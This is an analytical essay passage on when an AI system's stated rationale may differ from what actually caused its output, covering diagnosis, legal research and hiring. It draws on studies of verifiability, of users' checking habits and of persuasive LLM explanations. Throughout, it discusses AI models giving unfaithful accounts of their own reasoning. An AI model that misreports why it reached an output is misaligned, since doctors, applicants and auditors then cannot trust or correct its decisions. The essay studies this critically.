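Points scores and extract-then-rule systems suit hiring well because an employer can decide what a job requires before anyone applies and has good reason to apply the same criteria to everyone. The criteria may still be bad, but the employer, the applicant and a court can see what they are.

Fixed rules also work well for matching a patient to a guideline, and they make it easier for a doctor to review the basis of the recommendation, as the FDA's exemption requires. But not all guidance can be written as a fixed rule. The system described in *MedGuideX* (2026) turns guidelines into decision trees and discards any recommendation that doesn't name a concrete action or can't take the form "if this condition, then this action". It would probably discard advice to weigh a frail patient's wishes against the risks of surgery.

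These systems are poorly suited to open-ended diagnosis because nobody can list in advance every finding that might matter. For the woman with joint pain and fatigue, a rule that didn't include her disease would give a wrong answer, even if the reasons it stated were exactly the ones it used. If a language model could add new findings and set their weights, the doctor would again not know what had determined the result. A fixed rule is more useful for a narrower question, such as how likely a clot is once a doctor suspects one.

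Legal argument is difficult for a different reason, which is that it depends on comparing cases, and no rule fixes how much each similarity counts. A quoted passage can establish that a landlord who accepts rent during negotiations doesn't grant a new lease, but not whether two phone calls and an unanswered email count as negotiations. The shopkeeper's lawyer has to argue that her case is more like one precedent than another.

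## When a useful but unfaithful rationale is acceptable

Doctors and lawyers will keep using software whose stated reasons may not be its real ones, because nobody can reduce open-ended diagnosis or legal argument to a fixed rule. Much of what it writes is still useful. A list of findings that leads a doctor to the right disease helps the patient even if the model had already selected the disease before writing the list.

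I think an unfaithful rationale is acceptable if all five of these conditions hold:

1. The reader can check the claims she relies on without using the model.
2. She has the time, access and skill to check them, and she does check them.
3. Nobody's rights depend on what caused the output.
4. Nobody is using the rationale to find the model's faults.
5. The software presents the rationale as an argument for the output, not as an account of how the output arose.

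### Claims that a reader can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the best argument for requiring checkable claims. In its main example, a person has to say whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and an AI system answers yes. If the system gives only its answer, she must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the route, she can check the answer by following the line to the exit, without knowing how the system found it.

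Explanations of this kind can make even a poor system useful. Suppose someone sorts pictures correctly 80% of the time and an AI system manages only 10%, but its explanations always let her recognise its correct answers. She accepts those and works out the rest herself:

accuracy together = 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.80) = 0.82

Without such explanations she couldn't tell which tenth of the answers to accept, and would do better to ignore the system.

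A faithful explanation can be less helpful than one that people can check. Fok and Weld describe a system that wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most. The review praises the special effects but concludes that the film was terrible. The highlights may show exactly what misled the system, but a person still has to read the whole review to find out that the answer is wrong. Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, whether people can verify an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful.

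Researchers examined 29 tests from earlier studies to see whether a person and an AI system together did better than either did alone. The pair did better in all five tests where the explanation let people check the answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the system's answer and confidence score were enough to produce the improvement without an explanation.

The split is weaker evidence than it appears, because the results had already been published when Fok and Weld decided which explanations were checkable. The five successes also all came from quiz questions, encyclopedia searches, multiple-choice tests and mazes, while the failures included tests on sepsis treatment, lending and pretrial detention.

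A lawyer can check an AI's legal claim by reading the court decision it cites, much as a person can check a drawn route by following it. Checking a clinical finding is less conclusive. A doctor who confirms that a patient's calf is swollen still needs other evidence of a clot, such as a scan.

### Readers who could check but don't

Most people who could check an AI system's sources seem not to. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that pointing at a source and clicking on one each happened less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. ChatGPT's users were the most active, pointing at a source about 22% of the time and clicking on one about 12% of the time. Users were satisfied with the answers, even from a system whose references were less accurate.

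Whether people check an AI's answer may depend more on the person than on the question. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions with a chatbot's help. Eighty-two consulted sources outside the AI system for all six questions, while 63 never did. An average rate of checking can therefore hide a serious problem. If a hospital finds that its doctors verify half of the software's suggestions, some may verify everything and others nothing.

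Professional training doesn't guarantee checking either. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 30 peer reviewers, whose job is to read scientific papers critically, and 23 said they didn't check references thoroughly. Of 75 authors, 13 said they had cited papers suggested by an AI system without reading them. The samples are small, but people have little reason to exaggerate such habits.

An organisation that wants to rely on readers to catch errors has to measure how many they catch. A law firm could plant 20 wrong citations in practice memos and count how many its lawyers find. If they find 12, they miss 40% of the errors, and the firm should not treat its memos as verified, even if its policy requires lawyers to check every citation.

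The reader also needs enough skill to check the answer, though less than she would need to produce it. Fok and Weld draw on research on group problem solving, which found that a correct answer spreads when the other members know enough to recognise it. A junior doctor who doesn't think of lupus on her own can still use a rationale for it if she knows which rashes and antibodies fit the disease.

### Rights, faults and labels

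The payroll clerk can easily confirm that she has never used the program named in the advertisement, but her legal rights may depend on whether that was why she was rejected. When they do, a sound argument for rejecting her can't replace the actual reason.

An employer could solve this by making the stated reason true. Suppose a recruiter ignores the score, rejects everyone who has never used the program, and interviews otherwise qualified applicants who have used it, including those with employment gaps. The recruiter is then actually rejecting the clerk for lack of experience with the program, however the software arrived at its score. But she has to apply the requirement to applicants with high scores too, because otherwise the score would still determine who gets an interview.

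A plausible argument is also useless to someone looking for a fault. If a hospital asks why its software missed a clot, and the software gives a plausible argument for pneumonia, the safety team may spend weeks examining how it reads chest X-rays when the problem was a referral letter. A larger model may not help. Mayne and colleagues found that larger models gave more informative explanations within one family of openly available models, but they saw no clear trend among the leading commercial ones.

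Fok and Weld exclude debugging and auditing from their argument, and they accept that faithful explanations may help a person learn over time what a system can do. The exception for learning is broad, because a doctor may use the same software hundreds of times a year, and each rationale she reads affects how much she trusts the next one. The hospital should tell her directly where the software has failed in tests, rather than leave her to infer it from the rationales.

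A doctor can check whether the findings in a list support a clot, but not whether they are why the system suggested one. The heading "Findings that support a clot" is therefore better than "Why the system suggested a clot", and changing it takes the developer almost no work. But the new heading doesn't help an applicant who is entitled to know what caused a decision, and a party with an interest in the outcome can still give a misleading explanation under an honest-looking label.

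Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging a model's explanations partly by whether they help people make good decisions, which they call actionability. They suggest experiments that compare accuracy, time, workload and harmful overrides with and without the explanation, but their position paper reports no such experiment. They also warn that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is right for readers who take the explanation as an account of the model or who can't check it, but too strong for a lawyer who has read the cited decision.

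### Nine uses compared

The table applies the five conditions to three uses in each field. "Acceptable" means the rationale may misdescribe what caused the software's output, but its facts and citations must still be correct.

| Use | Is an unfaithful rationale acceptable? | What is needed, and how strictly | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: differential diagnosis with guideline citations | Yes, if there is time to review it | Record accuracy and source support for every claim the doctor relies on | The doctor, who also makes her own list |
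| Medicine: urgent risk alert | No | Accurate readings, and causal faithfulness for the main factor if the alert states one | The hospital, before use and in audits |
| Medicine: explanation written for a patient | Yes, if it gives the doctor's own reasons | Full record accuracy, and a close match to the doctor's main reasons | The doctor, before the patient sees it |
| Law: verified memo | Yes | Full source support for every legal claim | The lawyer, who also searches for contrary authority |
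| Law: prediction of a case's outcome | For the legal argument, but not for the percentage | Source support for the argument, and causal faithfulness for the main factors behind the percentage | The lawyer for the argument, tests on past cases for the percentage |
| Law: draft judgment | Only if the judge decides independently | Full source support and record accuracy, and reasons that are the judge's own | The judge, then any appeal court |
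| Hiring: suggested interview questions | Yes | Record accuracy for each fact about the applicant | The recruiter, with the employer comparing questions across groups |
| Hiring: coaching feedback | Yes for practice, no as the reason for a decision | Record accuracy for what the person said or did | The person being coached |
| Hiring: rejection reason | No | Causal faithfulness and completeness for every factor that decided the result | The employer or an auditor, by rerunning the application |

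The verified memo and the rejection reason are the clearest cases, because the lawyer can confirm everything he needs by reading and the applicant can confirm almost nothing. Several of the other cases depend on details that the table can't show.

An unfaithful reason on an urgent alert can be more dangerous than no reason, because a nurse may have time to read one line but not to review the alert. Suppose a sepsis alarm gives a fast heart rate as its reason, when rising blood lactate, a sign that the tissues may be short of oxygen, actually triggered it. The nurse has just seen the patient walk back from the bathroom, so she attributes the heart rate to the walk and dismisses a correct alarm.

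If the hospital wants the screen to show a reason, it should first change the readings in old records to confirm that the software displays the factor that contributed most. The nurse's trust in the alarm has to come from testing the alarm on earlier patients' data. Fok and Weld argue that relying on a system is appropriate when people can expect it to do better than they would, even if it is sometimes wrong. That standard suits an alarm because the hospital can apply it before the emergency.

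Few patients can check a medical explanation in a letter written by a language model. But a patient mainly needs to know why his doctor chose his treatment, and she can check whether the letter gets that right. Suppose she changes a man's blood pressure drug because it made his ankles swell, and asks a model to write to him. The letter says the old drug wasn't controlling his blood pressure, which is a common reason for a change but not hers. If she sends it uncorrected and another doctor offers him the same drug two years later, he will see no reason to refuse it.

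The first doctor would have caught the mistake by reading the letter before it went out. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models can omit or invent causes when they turn a technical explanation into plain language, so they recommend a verification step. If software recommends a treatment and explains it directly to the patient, nobody with the skill to check the explanation sees it first.

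A tool predicts that the shopkeeper has a 70% chance of winning a claim worth $50,000 and cites two decisions about landlords who accept rent. Her lawyer can read the decisions and confirm that both help her, but he can't confirm the 70% that way. The result of the case won't confirm it either, since a person with a 70% chance of winning loses three times in ten.

The figure still determines whether she should accept an offer of $30,000, because her claim is worth $35,000 at 70% and $25,000 at 50%, ignoring legal costs. If the tool based the figure on the judge's record of siding with tenants, the lawyer needs to know, because the figure would no longer apply if another judge took over the case. He can use the two decisions in court whether or not they influenced the prediction, but before he relies on the percentage, he needs evidence that about 70% of the people to whom the tool gave about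 a 70% chance won their cases.

**Coaching feedback.** The payroll clerk practises for interviews with a program, which tells her that her answer about a late payroll gave no example of what she did. She can replay the answer to check this, and adding an example is good advice whatever led the program to suggest it. If an employer sends her the same feedback after rejecting her, she will take it as the reason. The employer should then give the actual reason or, if the feedback played no part in the decision, say so.

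**Interview questions.** If software suggests asking about a change of payroll system, a recruiter can confirm that the résumé mentions one before she asks, and the applicant's answer gives her new evidence. But the software might suggest harder questions for an applicant named Lakisha than for one named Emily, even if it gives a good reason for each question. Employers can avoid most of this by asking everyone the same core questions and testing whether the other questions change when only the applicant's name is changed.

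### Whether a convincing rationale discourages checking

The conditions assume that reading a rationale doesn't make people less careful. There is good evidence against this. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. The answers came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

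Participants were also more confident in their own answers, and less likely to ask a follow-up question, when Theta gave an explanation, sources or both. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that participants who verified the sources were better at judging when to rely on Theta, though they still followed some wrong answers.

Faults in an explanation can make readers more cautious. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those less. But an unfaithful rationale can be consistent, and a model that writes better will leave fewer faults for readers to notice.

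Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not check the answers they were given. They showed high school graduates eight very hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The table gives acceptance rates for three of the groups, calculated from the published accuracy figures.

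| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations written to support an answer persuade people without informing them. Their figures are more favorable to such explanations, because the one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which they call "false trust", was highest in the group that saw no explanation (47.3%). Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily explain a five-point difference and might explain the 11-point difference between the one-sided and two-sided arguments.

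The two-sided version still looks the most promising, and it resembles the format that Herrewijnen and colleagues propose for doctors. Unlike a case for one answer, it gives the reader something to weigh. Kim's results suggest showing the sources before any explanation, or without one. For example, a legal research tool could show the passage from the decision first and let the lawyer open the tool's commentary afterwards.

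An unfaithful rationale is not acceptable if its readers have stopped checking the AI's output. If a hospital finds that doctors catch fewer planted errors when the software gives reasons than when it gives only a suggestion, the reasons are harmful, and the hospital should remove them even if every one is plausible.

### What a reader can't find in the text

Checking every statement in a rationale doesn't reveal what it leaves out. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a version of their maze that has three exits, where the question is which one is nearest. A line drawn to one exit proves that a person can reach it, but not that the other two are farther away. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, because the person could then compare them.

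A differential diagnosis is like the second maze, because confirming the findings listed under lupus doesn't rule out the other diseases. A rationale that gives the evidence for and against each candidate lets the doctor compare them, but it doesn't help with a disease the model left out.

Whether the rationale is acceptable depends on how she uses it. If she uses it to add ideas to her own list, she relies only on claims that she can check. If she concludes from it that nothing else is worth considering, she relies on a claim that nothing in the text supports, and the rationale fails the first condition. A more faithful rationale still wouldn't reveal a disease that the model never evaluated, or a court decision that a research tool never retrieved.

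The rejected applicant's case is different because her rationale left out something that affected the result. She can't search for the missing factor the way a doctor can search for another diagnosis, and nobody can list every fact about her that the software might have used. The objection holds in her case, so the table lists completeness as a requirement for a rejection reason.

### Whether people meet the same standard

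People also give reasons that aren't their real ones. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue on this ground that critics hold AI to a standard that human decision-makers don't meet. A loan officer may prefer a well-dressed applicant without realising it. A judge who has settled on a fair result may then search the precedents for support. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people object more to algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide, as Emma Young (2022) reports in an article for the British Psychological Society.

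Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of AI decisions to resemble the reasons people give one another, which are short and pick out the factors that mattered most. A description of a network's internal connections would help a loan applicant no more than a description of the loan officer's brain. They think the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or an AI makes the decision. They accept that if AI became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, holding it to a stricter standard would probably be justified.

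This is a good argument against demanding technical detail, but it does little to excuse a false reason. In one of their model explanations, a car insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night. The explanation is short and needs no mathematics, but it makes a causal claim, which is false if the insurer would have refused her that rate anyway. Their standard would allow an employer to say "We rejected you because of the three-year gap in your employment", but not to give the reason in the payroll clerk's file.

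*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) likewise points out that hiring committees give coarse reasons, such as unconvincing references, and that nobody expects them to report their members' neural activity. It bases the demand for transparency on the autonomy of the person affected. Human decisions can threaten that autonomy as much as automated ones, so the same demand applies to both. Discrimination law already applies it to human recruiters, since an applicant may try to prove that the stated reason was a pretext.

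Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that AI should be held to a stricter standard than people. He says people's hidden reasoning is similar from person to person, and we know from long experience roughly how it goes wrong. But the hidden processes of AI systems vary with their data and goals, and they change quickly. A system could therefore give reasons as plausible as a person's while discriminating in ways nobody has learned to look for.

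Hill's argument is brief and contains no measurements, but the hiring experiments described earlier support part of it. Different models favoured different groups, and two closely related models favoured women for interviews and men for pay. A recruiter who has learned to watch for prejudice against women would not know which way to correct for a model's bias.

Zerilli and colleagues argue that scale doesn't justify treating software differently from people. One program may screen applicants for hundreds of employers, but they reply that some officials also affect millions of people, and that a larger effect simply means higher stakes. By their principle, widely used screening software and a person with the same power over who gets interviewed should both meet a high standard.

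The reason for a decision is also easier to check when software made it. An employer can rerun the software in minutes on the payroll clerk's application with the gap filled in, but it can't ask a recruiter to forget the clerk and judge her again. A recruiter may honestly not know what influenced her decision, but an employer that never reran the application doesn't have that excuse for giving the clerk the wrong reason.
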